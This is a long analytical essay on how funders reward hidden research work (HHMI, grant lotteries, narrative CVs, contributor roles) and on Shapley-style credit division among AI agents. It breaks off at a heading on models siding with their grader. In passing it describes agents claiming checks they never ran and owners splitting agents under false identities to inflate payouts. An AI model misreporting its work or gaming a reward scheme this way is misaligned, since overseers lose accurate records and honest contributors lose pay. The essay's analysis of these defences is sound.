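The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, funds individual biomedical researchers rather than specific projects and lets them change direction. Appointments now last seven years and can be renewed. In the 1980s and 1990s, the period the main study of the programme covers, they lasted five years. HHMI was lenient at the first renewal and phased out support for researchers whose appointments it did not renew. A standard NIH grant pays for a project described in advance, usually for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails may not get another grant.

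Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked mainly on NIH grants. They weighted the prize winners so that their records resembled those of the investigators before appointment, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers among the 1% most cited by 96%. Investigators also moved further from their earlier topics.

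The investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Total output rose by about as much, so flops did not become a larger share of their papers, but the share in the top 1% rose by roughly 40%.

These effects are large, but HHMI tries to pick people who are about to do something important, so selection might explain part of them. Two scientists with the same publications can differ in the unpublished idea they describe to a committee, and weighting by past records can't correct for that. HHMI also offers generous resources and prestige, which might increase citations even without its greater tolerance of failure. Prestige probably explains little, since Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) that an appointment increased citations to a scientist's existing papers only slightly and briefly.

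A laboratory experiment avoids the selection problem but is less realistic. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), people ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could make small changes to a strategy that worked fairly well or try something quite different. Some earned a fixed wage, others half of all profits, and others half of the profits from the last ten rounds only. Early failures did not reduce the last group's pay, and later success raised it. In the final round, 80% of that group were selling at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who shared in all profits.

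Both studies support delaying the reward when the best approach is unknown. An operator who deletes the lower-scoring half of its agents every week does the opposite, so an agent that spends three weeks on a difficult idea will be deleted before finishing it. But this kind of funding protects exploration more than checking or maintenance. HHMI renews appointments for scientific achievement, and Azoulay and his co-authors measured success by papers and citations, so an investigator who stopped refereeing would look no worse in their data.

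### Partial lotteries

A partial lottery keeps expert review but limits what reviewers have to decide. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used one since 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. Reviewers decide only whether an application is good enough, and the Academy draws the winners at random from those that pass. More than 2,000 applications had entered the draw by the time of the Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*, a collection of accounts from funders.

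A lottery changes who gains from polishing an application, and by how much. Suppose that 100 people apply, 40 deserve funding and there is money for 20. Under a ranking, moving from 21st place to 20th wins a grant. In a lottery among the 40, each has a 50% chance, so applicants well above the threshold for entry gain nothing from further polish. Those near the threshold do gain, but the incentive is half as strong as under the ranking, because passing brings a 50% chance of a grant instead of a certain one.

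The clearest result is a change in who applies. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* reports that after four rounds, non-white scholars' share of applications had risen from 25% to 35%, and their share of grants from 19% to 34%. These figures imply that non-white applicants succeeded about 70% as often as white ones before the lottery. If that ratio had stayed the same, the change in applications alone would have raised their share of grants to about 27%. So a little over half of the increase came from their larger share of applications, and the rest from more equal success rates.

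The draw can't favour anyone, but reviewers can still be biased when they decide who enters it. The comparison is between earlier and later rounds, so other changes in British universities could also have contributed. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that a wider range of institutions was also winning grants. The Academy extended the method to seed grants for early-career researchers in 2024.

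It also hoped to save time for assessors and applicants. A yes-or-no decision is quicker than a score, but if a lottery attracts more applicants, there are more applications to write and read. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its exploratory grants since 2013. Mengyao Liu and co-authors surveyed 126 of its applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), and most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. A lottery for these grants was favoured by 63%, but only 40% favoured one for other kinds of grant, and support was higher among past winners.

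The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a lottery only for proposals near the funding line. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 9, and a statistical model uses the scores to rank the proposals and estimate how uncertain each rank is. Proposals well above the line get funded. If several are too close to the line to separate, the foundation can choose among them at random. The width of the uncertainty range is a policy choice, since a wider range sends more proposals into the lottery.

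CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), a review written for the foundation, found that many panel members distrusted the system. They thought scores bunched at the top, which weakened the ranking and sent too many proposals into the draw. The consultants found these fears largely unfounded in the data and recommended explaining the method better. Agents' owners could likewise distrust a reward scheme they can't follow, even if it works well.

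Nobody has yet reported whether lotteries change the research that people do. The British Academy is well placed to find out what its grants achieve, because the winners and losers of a draw differ only by luck. But to learn whether a lottery selects better or worse projects than a ranking, a funder would have to use both methods and compare what the winners produced. A lottery also gives no direct credit for mentoring or replication. It can help people who do such work only by making a slightly weaker publication record less of a disadvantage. If extra proposals take little effort to write, applicants can improve their odds by submitting more of them, which would be a particular problem in a lottery among AI agents' proposals.

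### Narrative CVs

A narrative CV replaces or supplements a list of publications with a structured account of what someone has contributed. The British version, the Résumé for Research and Innovation, has four parts: generating knowledge, developing other people, supporting the research community and benefiting wider society. Researchers who train students or maintain a shared database can describe that work in it.

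A University of Cambridge trial has tested narrative CVs on real decisions, whereas most evaluations ask people whether they like the format. Ioppolo, Hampton and colleagues describe the trial in *Exploring the use of Résumé for Research and Innovation Narrative CVs*. The pilot covered five competitions for postdoctoral jobs in 2023. Applicants had to send a cover letter, a standard CV and a narrative CV. For each panel member, the researchers randomly chose which of the two CVs to include in each applicant's file. The panel member ranked the applicants, then received the missing CVs and ranked the applicants again. Two panel members could therefore judge the same person on different documents, which separates the effect of the format from the quality of the applicant.

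Of the 12 panel members interviewed afterwards, nine said seeing only the narrative CV would have made little or no difference to their ranking of the strongest applicants. Only one said it would have changed the shortlist, because a standard CV showed that an applicant had exaggerated in the narrative one. The pilot was small, and only 25 of the 64 applicants sent a narrative CV. Some of them left out important facts because they expected panels to read it alongside the standard CV.

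By November 2025 the trial had grown to 16 competitions, with 184 applicants and 594 rankings. In *Rethinking Academic Recruitment*, Ciampi (2025) reported that panel members still saw little effect from narrative CVs on shortlisting, and cared most about technical skills at that stage. In the rankings, narrative CVs seemed to help men and white applicants, the opposite of what many supporters hope for. They also seemed to help applicants from the Global South, although Ciampi also lists an advantage for people from British or European backgrounds. With so few applicants, these trends may disappear as the trial continues.

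In the Swiss foundation's format, applicants describe up to three major achievements and omit the full publication list. CultureBase and its partners surveyed more than 3,000 people and analysed the text of 6,756 CVs. Applicants mentioned something beyond research output in about 26% of the achievements, but most of these mentions were details of their own careers, such as skills or career breaks. They mentioned contributions to the research community, the category closest to mentoring, maintenance or checking, in only 7%. Journal articles made up 77% of the works applicants cited as evidence.

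Broader achievements appeared in 45% of funded applicants' CVs and 48% of unfunded applicants' CVs. CultureBase concludes that applicants can safely include them. But the figures also give little sign that panels reward them, and a format meant to recognise such work should do more than keep panels from penalising it. The comparison does not adjust for the rest of the application, so it can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

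Among outside reviewers, 73% found the format useful, compared with 37% of panel members. Panel members have to compare many applicants, so they may feel the lack of a standard list more. They can easily find one elsewhere, and one member told the evaluators, "first thing you do, Google Scholar, everybody". Removing the list from the form thus sent panel members to sources that applicants could not control. CultureBase advised the foundation to name one permitted source and keep its ban on the impact factor and the h-index.

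Luxembourg's National Research Fund (FNR) has used narrative CVs since 2021. Its *Feedback from applicants and reviewers (2021–2023) and what we’re researching next* reports that the share of satisfied applicants rose from 48% to 64% over three years. But the share who answered the survey fell from over half to 28%, so dissatisfied applicants may have stopped replying. About three-quarters of applicants said that a narrative CV took longer to write than an ordinary one. The fund has commissioned a study of 1,211 CVs to see whether their content affects who gets funding.

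The evidence elsewhere is similar. *Everything (we think) we know about narrative CVs* (Stroobants, 2025) summarises a review of existing evaluations, which found broad acceptance of the format but judged it too early to say whether most of the intended outcomes had followed. Narrative CVs let people describe wider contributions, but reviewers need more support to value them. CoARA's *Narrative CV* (2026) notes that most studies observe the format in use rather than run controlled trials, partly because funders want to treat all applicants alike.

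Observation can still show how a narrative CV changes a panel's discussion. Researchers from RoRI (2025) watched panels at Dutch, Swiss and German funders and interviewed the members. One member had opposed an applicant who "looked great on the numbers" because the CV suggested a toxic working environment, which a publication count would not have revealed. The researchers found that reviewers made better use of the format when they understood its purpose than when they saw it as a rule against impact factors, according to DORA's *Building the evidence base for narrative CVs*. Critics in the Netherlands have objected to the extra discretion, complaining that criteria such as academic citizenship had turned funding into a lottery, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Open science ‘has turned Dutch research funding into lottery’*.

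### Fluent writing as a new target

A narrative CV gives applicants a reason to improve how they describe their work, even if the work stays the same. In *Writing and reviewing narrative CVs* (Frith, Hutton and colleagues, 2026), 55 reviewers rated 27 CVs by researchers from under-represented groups, and gave lower ratings to those with less language of agency and ownership. University of Surrey's *How do researchers write Narrative CVs?* (2025), from the same project, reports that writers who had received feedback used more of this language. Coaching might therefore improve a score without changing the contribution. The sample is small, though, and people with stronger records may also write about them more confidently.

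Coaching is scarce. In Luxembourg, 54% of applicants said they had received little or no support. AI could let everyone produce confident prose, which would remove one unfair advantage but also make the prose less informative.

The closest evidence comes from job applications. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, gave some members a tool that wrote a cover letter in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million applications in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Access to the tool led applicants to send letters more closely tailored to the job, especially those who had previously tailored them least. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%, while the correlation between a reply and the applicant's reputation score on the site rose by 22%. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool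 may not explain all of these market-wide changes.

If reviewers of narrative CVs respond in the same way, they will go back to the track records that the format was supposed to make less important. About 70% of reviewers in Luxembourg already look up applicants online, mostly to verify publications, education and career history. They can't as easily verify that an applicant rescued a struggling student's project. AI-written narratives could therefore reduce recognition for hard-to-measure work, because reviewers would trust only claims they can confirm in a database.

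AI already helps to write many grant applications. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) counts how often 221,425 summaries of funded projects contain words that language models overuse. After ChatGPT appeared, the frequency of these words rose by 54% at UKRI, 52% at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and 27% at NIH. It has recently fallen at UKRI and the NSF, but this may only mean that newer models use other words or that writers have learned to delete these ones.

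The link between AI-assisted writing and winning funding seems to depend on the funder. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential proposals from two American universities, including unfunded ones, and compares proposals by the same scientist. Going from low to high estimated AI use was associated with a 4-point higher chance of funding at NIH, but with no significant difference at the National Science Foundation. At both agencies, proposals with more AI involvement were closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Style alone does not seem to explain this, because older summaries stayed about as distinctive after a model rewrote them. These findings are correlations, and scientists may use AI more for their safer ideas. The findings are also about project summaries, not CVs.

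A Dutch experiment suggests that panels may already pay less attention to long texts than applicants assume. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* describes a competition for grants of €800,000 in which a random half of the panel members saw full proposals and the others saw only one-paragraph summaries. Both groups had the applicants' CVs. Withholding the proposals had no detectable effect on the rankings. Fluent proposals that take little effort to write may therefore do little harm in such a competition, but the result also means that panels rely more on CVs.

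Four in five applicants to Innovate UK, which funds business research, now use generative AI, according to Salter and Salandra's *Rebuilding the Assessment System* (2026). They point out that plausible applications have become much easier to write but no easier to assess. Their audit of 34,869 assessments also found that assessors in effect made a single judgement across the agency's ten criteria. Adding a criterion for mentoring or maintenance might therefore just record the reviewer's general impression again.

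Hosseini, Earp and Mann, writing in *Research Evaluation* in 2026, still recommend stronger narrative CVs, along with testimony from other people, but they accept that AI can manipulate such accounts. UKRI has responded with measures that began in October 2026, including interviews for higher-risk awards. An interview is harder to outsource to AI, but it takes more of the experts' time and gives confident speakers an advantage. Interviewing an AI agent would add little, because it can generate its answers as easily as its CV. A sponsor would do better to ask the agents that relied on the work and compare their answers with the logs.

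### Research culture and unusual outputs in Britain

The UK's funding bodies tried to reward universities directly for supporting the work that papers don't show. In the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), outputs counted for 60% of the result, impact outside universities for 25% and the research environment for 15%. In 2023 the organisers proposed renaming the research environment "people, culture and environment" for the 2029 REF, raising its weight to 25% and cutting outputs to 50%. About £2 billion a year depends on the results, so the change would have moved about £200 million a year if funding followed these weights.

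They then ran a pilot with 40 institutions in eight subject areas. Panels looked for evidence of strategy, responsibility, connectivity, inclusivity and development. Such a pilot can show whether panels can grade this evidence and how much work it takes, but not whether the grades would make anyone a better supervisor or a more careful checker.

Critics objected that universities would spend heavily on collecting data and writing policies, and that panels would grade the documents instead of the culture. Some also thought a research assessment should give more weight to research. Supporters replied that good research depends on how institutions treat people, and that universities would keep neglecting whatever the exercise did not reward. Both sides could be right, because universities may respond to the money by improving only what panels can see, as the multi-task model would predict.

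The organisers paused the work in September 2025. That December they replaced the plan with a part called "strategy, people and research environment", worth 20%, and set outputs at 55%. The new part still covers culture, but within a broader assessment of how universities plan and support research. No results yet show how universities will respond, and they will have years to prepare the evidence.

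The REF has also long accepted datasets, software, exhibitions and other non-written outputs, but universities rarely submit them. In Wonkhe's *We say we value diverse research, but can we assess it?* (August 2026), Ola Thomson and Gemma Derrick of the University of Bristol report that written outputs such as articles and books made up over 97% of submissions in 2014 and 2021. They argue that reviewers have too little experience of non-written outputs, and that the criteria suit written ones better.

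This pattern can sustain itself. Universities submit articles because they expect panels to know how to judge them, and panels never learn to judge software because nobody submits any. The 2029 rules encourage a wider range of submissions, but a university that expects articles to score more reliably has little reason to be the first to submit software. A funder could end this cycle by commissioning trial assessments of software that don't affect funding. A sponsor of AI agents could run similar trials on maintenance before deciding how to price it.

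### Contributor roles

The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, lists 14 kinds of contribution to a paper. They include writing, analysis and securing funds, but also curating data, developing software and "validation", which covers checking that results can be reproduced. Many journals now publish a statement of who did what, and some let authors say whether a contributor led, shared or supported a role.

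Such a statement makes some hidden work visible, so readers can tell the student who cleaned the data from the professor who raised the money. But the statement does not show how much anyone did or how well. It also covers only the authors, which leaves out someone who maintains a program that thousands of papers use or who finds an error after publication.

Authors also report their own contributions unreliably. In *Reliability of disclosure forms of authors' contributions*, Ilakovac and colleagues (2007) asked corresponding authors who had submitted papers to a medical journal to describe their contributions twice. More than two-thirds changed at least one answer about themselves. Herz and colleagues (2020) asked co-authors to estimate their own shares of joint papers, and the shares tended to add up to more than 100%. People may exaggerate, but they also remember their own work better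 than their co-authors' work. The 2007 study predates CRediT, whose standard definitions might reduce the inconsistency.

Nobody seems to have tested whether publishing these roles leads scientists to do more checking or data curation. It would do so only if committees rewarded the roles, which would also give authors a stronger motive to claim them. A paper can easily list someone under "validation" even if they never reran the analysis.

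The system that runs AI agents can record every file they change and every test they start, so there is no need to rely on the agents' memory. A sponsor could use this log to fill in the equivalent of a CRediT statement automatically and to catch an agent that claimed a check it never ran. The log would not show what each check was worth, so a sponsor that pays by shares would still need a way to value the recorded activity.

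## How credit is computed among AI agents, and what the formulas miss

Most proposals for dividing a payment among agents start from the Shapley value, the average value that an agent adds over all the orders in which the group could assemble. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953. For a group of *n* agents, agent *i* gets

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

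The sum runs over every set *S* of agents that excludes *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of agents in *S*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of *S* join before *i* if the agents join one at a time in random order. The second bracket is the value *i* adds to *S*, as measured by the value function *v*.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions for every value function:

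- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the value of the whole group's result.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that add the same value to every set get equal shares.
- **Null player:** an agent that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** an agent's share of two jobs together is the sum of its shares of each.

The conditions that lead many people to call the shares fair take the value function as given. If that function assigns no value to checks, the null-player condition guarantees that an agent that only checks work earns nothing.

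Exact shares also take a lot of work to compute, because they require a value for every possible group of agents. Four agents can form 15 groups, ten can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million. To divide $10,000 among four agents, the month they all worked together supplies one of the 15 values, but finding the other 14 by experiment would mean repeating the month 14 times with smaller groups. Language models also give different answers each time, so each value may need several runs. Sampling some of the possible orders reduces the work but introduces error.

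A method that needs fewer runs is to remove one agent, rerun the job and credit that agent with the drop in value. This takes only one extra run per agent, but the credits may not add up to the total value of the job. If two agents can each do the whole job, removing either changes nothing, so both get zero. If the job needs both, each gets credit for all of it, because removing either destroys the result.

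### What a checker earns

Suppose a producer makes an error in 10% of runs. A checker catches every error, and the producer then corrects it at no cost. A correct result is worth 1 and an uncaught error is worth 0. The checker produces nothing on its own.

In nine runs out of ten there is no error, so the checker adds nothing and the producer gets the full 1. In the tenth, the result is worth 0 without the checker and 1 with it. The checker adds 1 if it joins after the producer and 0 if it joins first, so averaging over the two orders gives each agent 0.5. Across all ten runs, the checker earns an average of 0.05 per run and the producer 0.95.

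Now suppose an uncaught error does harm worth 10, perhaps because other agents build on it. In a run with an error, the checker raises the value from −10 to 1 and gets half of the 11-point difference, or 5.5. Its average rises to 0.55 and the producer's falls to 0.45. If an uncaught error does harm worth *c*, the checker earns 0.05 × (1 + *c*) on average, which equals the whole value of the result when *c* is 19. The checker does the same work in every case, so its pay depends almost entirely on someone's estimate of *c*, which the Shapley formula cannot supply.

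The checker could also earn nothing because it prevents errors. Suppose the producer makes no errors because it knows that a checker will read its work. If the sponsor computes credit from the record of each run, the checker gets none, since every result was already correct before it was checked. Rerunning the job from the start without the checker might bring back the errors, and with them the 0.05, but only if the producer knows that the checker is gone. If training has made the producer habitually careful, even a rerun would show no benefit from the checker, and the sponsor might drop the checker just before the habit fades.

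| Case | Checker | Producer |
|---|---|---|
| An uncaught error is worth 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| An uncaught error costs 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| The checker's presence prevents errors, and credit comes from the record | 0 | 1 |

The checker who found the leaked test questions has a similar problem. This checker adds value only by improving the decision that follows the check. Paying by the claimed saving penalises the checker, and paying by the true saving does not help, because the change to the training procedure saves 4% whether or not anyone checks it.

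Suppose adopting the change costs as much as a 6% saving is worth. The sponsor would adopt it without the check and lose the equivalent of 2%, but rejects it after the check and loses nothing. The value function now reflects the check's benefit, but the group's result is worth zero, so there is no money to share. If we treat the other three agents as one, the checker's Shapley value is the equivalent of 1%, and the others are charged the same amount. A sponsor who does not want to fine agents for honest mistakes would have to pay for such checks out of a separate budget.

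### Estimating credit among language-model agents

Calculating exact shares requires too much computation, so recent systems estimate them. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves much of this work to the agents. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan will help or harm the others and proposes a payment. After the task, it estimates its own contribution and negotiates a final division.

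In the simplest test, one agent can pull a lever at a cost of 1, which lets another leave through a door and earn 10. Neither agent gains by pulling the lever without being paid. Together they can gain 9, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5, and the agent that escapes should pay the other 5.5. When agents had no way to negotiate, they consistently failed to escape. With ordinary negotiation, they sometimes succeeded. With the full system, they succeeded and split the gain almost equally.

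In a harder test, closer to the problem of hidden work, four heroes fight a monster. Each earns 2 points for an attack but only 0.5 for healing a colleague or drawing the monster's attacks. With ordinary negotiation, the agents favoured attacking and neglected to draw the monster's attacks. With the full system, they shared that job and performed better. This suggests that expected payments can shift language-model agents toward support work, at least in a game whose rules make the value of that work fairly obvious.

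The formula that Hua and colleagues print for the final division is not the Shapley value, because it uses the loss from removing an agent from the full group as that agent's contribution to every smaller group too. The average therefore equals the removal credit. In the lever game, the formula would credit each agent with 9 when there is only 9 to share, whereas their worked example correctly gives 4.5. The agents negotiate after the calculation, so it is hard to say how much the formula affected the results.

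Hua and colleagues also tested the system on two small programming projects in ChatDev, a simulated software company with six roles. They compared each role's reward with a range based on its lines of code, design decisions, documents and bug fixes. Seven of the 12 rewards fell within the range. In one project, the chief technology officer and the programmer each got 25%, but the officer's range had a maximum of 11.7% and the programmer's had a minimum of 30.9%. The ranges are themselves based on a weighted count of visible output. A reviewer who read all the code and found no bugs would score nothing for the review, so close agreement with the ranges would not show that the system rewards hard-to-measure work.

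*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using credit as a reward during training, but includes no experiments. When a group of agents succeeds, the method would divide the group's score by Shapley value, and an AI judge would then spread each agent's share over its individual messages. When a group fails, the method would find the first error, penalise the message that contained it and reward later attempts to repair the damage. An agent that spotted the problem but could not save the run would still get some reward, which it would not get from a share of the final score.

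One proposed way to estimate what a smaller group would have done is to replay the record up to the removed agent's first message and let the others continue from there. This saves computation and keeps the comparison close to the original run. But if one agent produces work before another checks it, removing the checker leaves that work unchanged in the replay, including any care the producer took because it expected a check. The checker would then get no credit for the errors this care prevented.

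*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents a method that computes credit without reruns. An AI model reads the transcript of a single run and traces each point the group scored back to the statements that supported it. In the paper's example, a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agent A extracts the symptoms and B infers the diagnosis from them, while C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the patient's record. The diagnosis needs either C alone or A and B together. Applying the Shapley formula to this rule gives C 6.67 points and A and B 1.67 each. Scoring each agent by the effect of removing it would give all three nothing, since the group can lose any one of them and still reach the diagnosis.

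They tested the method on 50 medical questions, each with three agents, and compared it with exact Shapley values:

| Method | Model calls per question | Agreement with the exact ranking (1 is perfect) | Total error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 95.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Removing one agent | 54.8 | 0.575 | 15.08 |
| Asking an AI judge for the shares | 13.7 | 0.479 | 12.90 |
| Tracing the transcript | 13.7 | 0.814 | 6.61 |

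Tracing took a quarter as many calls as removal and was considerably more accurate. With four agents, tracing's agreement fell to 0.665, still well above removal's 0.443. The exact calculation for four agents took 15 times as many calls as tracing.

The agents in this test worked separately on different parts of each question, and the experimenters then combined their answers. No agent checked, corrected or coordinated the others, so the test provides little evidence of whether the method pays for such work. Jiang and colleagues also left out scoring criteria on which the AI judge disagreed with itself, which a sponsor who has to pay for every result could not do. When the researchers asked the judge three times about each of 206 criteria, it gave split verdicts on 22% of them for at least one group of agents.

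Some of the method's mistakes would matter for replication. In one case, two agents independently suggested the same tropical disease, but the method credited only one because it rated the other's wording as too definite. In another, all three agents failed to warn against a poorly supported treatment, but the method penalized only one.

A checker's pay would depend heavily on how the agents pass messages. If the final writer receives only results that the checker has forwarded, the group's whole score depends on the checker, which would get as large a share as the producer even if it approved everything without reading it. If the writer instead takes results directly from the producer, and the checker only reports that it found no errors, the checker would get nothing, however careful it had been.

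Jiang and colleagues also planted errors in each agent's work in four more complicated workflows and measured how far the group's score fell. For medium and strong errors, the drops matched the estimated credit well, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. But some agents that contributed little content could still bring down the whole system. The maintainer in the group of four may be such an agent, because its share of the content could be tiny even though a fault in its code would ruin everyone's experiments. A sponsor could test for this by planting faults in a copy of the system, and pay for reliability separately from content.

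### How splitting raises an owner's share

Yang and colleagues say that an agent gets almost no credit for duplicating another's work, which is true when credit is measured by removing the agent but not under the Shapley value. Suppose two agents can each supply the same result, worth 1. By symmetry, each gets a half. If the owner of one registers it under two names, the credit is split three ways and the owner collects two thirds. With nine names, the owner would collect nine tenths. The group produces nothing extra, so the owner's gain comes entirely out of the honest agent's share.

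Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that an agent paid by the Shapley value never lowers its total pay by posing as two identical agents, and can raise it. The proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that an agent never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. It also assumes that a copy adds nothing once the original or another copy is present.

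Copying an agent can raise its total credit. Only the first copy to join adds anything, but having more copies makes it more likely that one joins early, when few others are present and it can add more. In one example, an agent adds 3 alone, 2 on average if one other agent is present and 1 if two are. Each case is equally likely, so its share is 2. With two copies, the chances that the first copy joins when zero, one or two other agents are present become a half, a third and a sixth, and the copies' combined share rises to 2.33.

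The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, averages what an agent adds to each possible set of the other agents, weighting every set equally. Han and colleagues show that making one copy neither raises nor lowers the copier's total under this rule. But the copy can still reduce a competitor's pay. In the example with two identical agents, the one that copies itself still receives half in total, while the honest one's pay falls from a half to a quarter. Banzhaf payments also may not add up to the money available. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig, 2023) gives a case in which a result is worth 5 and the payments total 5.5.

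Splitting can also raise an owner's share when the pieces are not copies. If a result needs both dataset A and dataset B, each earns half the credit. In Burnat and Davidson (2026), *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, A's owner divides the dataset between two accounts so that the result needs all three parts. Each part then earns a third, so A's owner collects two thirds, as with duplicates. Burnat and Davidson conclude that no scheme can both pay exact Shapley values to whatever identities people submit and make splitting unprofitable in every case. An owner of AI agents could do the same by splitting a job between two agents when either could have done all of it.

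Changing the formula cannot solve the problem in general. Mazorra Roig studied rebates to blockchain users whose transactions jointly create value, in settings where an extra contributor never reduces the total value and no contributor pays in. Mazorra Roig proved that if a rule pays interchangeable contributors equally, and pays anyone at all, it cannot prevent both one person from profiting by posing as several and several people from profiting by posing as one.

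We can see why from results that need every contributor. If neither splitting nor merging can ever raise total pay, neither can change it, since each reverses the other. So if someone who produces the result alone is paid *s*, two necessary contributors must get *s*/2 each, and three must get *s*/3 each. But if one of the two splits into two identities, those identities get 2*s*/3 in total, when they should get *s*/2. These amounts are equal only if *s* is zero.

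Mazorra Roig also shows that if all *n* contributors are necessary, a symmetric rule that deters splitting can pay out at most *n*/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> of the value, even if it doesn't deter merging. That is half for four contributors and about 2% for ten. The proof covers every possible value function, so a rule for a narrower setting may pay out more. For instance, if each agent's work adds a fixed, measurable amount regardless of what the others do, the sponsor can pay according to that amount, and agents gain nothing by splitting or merging.

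A sponsor can also charge for identities. Burnat and Davidson point out that any fixed cost per identity limits how many identities an owner will split into. In both two-agent examples above, charging a sixth of the result's value for each extra identity would remove the profit from splitting. On a $10,000 result that is about $1,667, which would also keep out honest owners who wanted to add a small specialist agent.

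Burnat and Davidson's own fix is to treat contributions that appear to be the same as a single contributor. They group these contributions using evidence such as a shared source or close similarity, and keep one representative of each group. They apply the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value or a similar rule to the groups, and divide each group's share among its members. If the evidence is good and the division within groups gives no advantage to extra names, an agent gains nothing by splitting its work among them.

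They tested this in simulated markets for training data. One measure was a cheating provider's total pay divided by what it would have earned honestly:

| Method | Duplicates or near-duplicates under several names | Separate pieces under three names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 1.74 | 1.60 |
| Groups based on source or close similarity | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Groups based on perfect knowledge of ownership | 0.96 | 1.00 |

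Similarity was good evidence of copying, but it could not reveal that an owner had divided up a dataset, because nothing in the pieces connected them. Mistakenly grouping unrelated providers could also make cheating more profitable than under the ordinary Shapley value. When 40% of links between unrelated providers were wrong and members of a group shared equally, cheaters earned 2.46 times their honest pay. On one set of images, the defence worked at similarity thresholds of 0.90 or above, but on news articles it worked at 0.90 or below and failed at 0.95.

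These experiments used datasets, and applying the method to research agents would create a further problem. A successful replication produces nearly the same result as the original, so a system that groups similar results could mistake an honest replication for a copy. The sponsor would need logs showing that the second agent had rerun the experiment. It would also need a value function that counts added confidence in the original result, since otherwise the function would assign the second result no value even when the work was independent.

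### Credit through a record of use

All these methods divide the value of one job, but a library or a good question may be useful to other groups for years. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Google DeepMind's proposal for a wider market in AI-run science, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest logging every time an agent retrieves or builds on an earlier result, to form a graph of which results used which. When a result proves valuable, part of the reward flows back to the work behind it. They suggest a method such as PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages and which scores a page highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. They have not tested the idea or specified exact shares.

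Suppose a result earns $1,000, and each piece of work keeps half of what it receives and divides the other half equally among the things it used. The result used an experiment and a software library, and the experiment also used the library. The result keeps $500 and passes $250 each to the experiment and the library. The experiment keeps $125 and passes $125 to the library. The library used nothing else, so it keeps all $375 it receives. Its maintainer gets paid without having to show what would have happened if the library hadn't existed.

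That is also a weakness, because the $375 measures use rather than added value. It would be the same even if five free libraries could have done the job equally well. This library would earn much less under a Shapley calculation that included those alternatives.

Such a record would remove some of the faults of citation counts. Scientists forget to cite software, and they cite papers they haven't read. An automatic log would record the software each time an agent ran it, and would give no credit for work that no agent had opened. It could also credit whoever framed a question, provided that agents retrieved the question before answering it. Corrections would spread faster too. People keep citing some invalid findings for years, but Tomašev and colleagues propose notifying every agent that relied on a finding if an attempt to replicate it fails.

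An agent doesn't always benefit from what it retrieves. It can load 50 results and use one, or open a result only to refute it. Jiang and colleagues describe a possible test of whether one statement supports another, which is to remove the earlier statement and see whether the model becomes much less likely to produce the later one. This would help filter out links that don't reflect real support, but it would bring back some of the computation that reruns require.

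Owners would have new ways to manufacture use, much as scientists cite themselves. In the example, the experimenter could divide its work into two steps, the second of which uses only the first:

| | Original payment | Payment after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | $500 | $500 |
| Experiment | $125 | $187.50 |
| Library | $375 | $312.50 |

Even with an accurate log, the experimenter would have taken $62.50 from the maintainer. A sponsor who knew who owned each agent could merge the two steps, but someone would have to decide which divisions of work are artificial. Tomašev and colleagues call for strict identity checks in their market, partly to stop one party from posing as many agents.

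Several kinds of useful work could go unpaid because no later result would link back to them. If an agent reads a negative result and abandons its plan, it produces no result through which the negative result's producer could be paid, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging for access to negative results instead. An agent that stops two others from running the same job also produces no later result. A checker's report that it found no errors may not be an input to anything. The sponsor could require every result to link to a check before anyone else can use it, which would give the checker a share of all later rewards, but the link would be the same whether the check took a second or a day.

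## Experiments on AI agents and AI reviewers that are scored

Paying for checks will produce more careful checking only if someone or something responds to the payment. The incentive models assume a response. Researchers have tested this assumption in AI agents mainly by rewarding them during training, and to a lesser extent by giving them larger compute budgets or writing encouragement into their instructions.

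### Models that side with their grader

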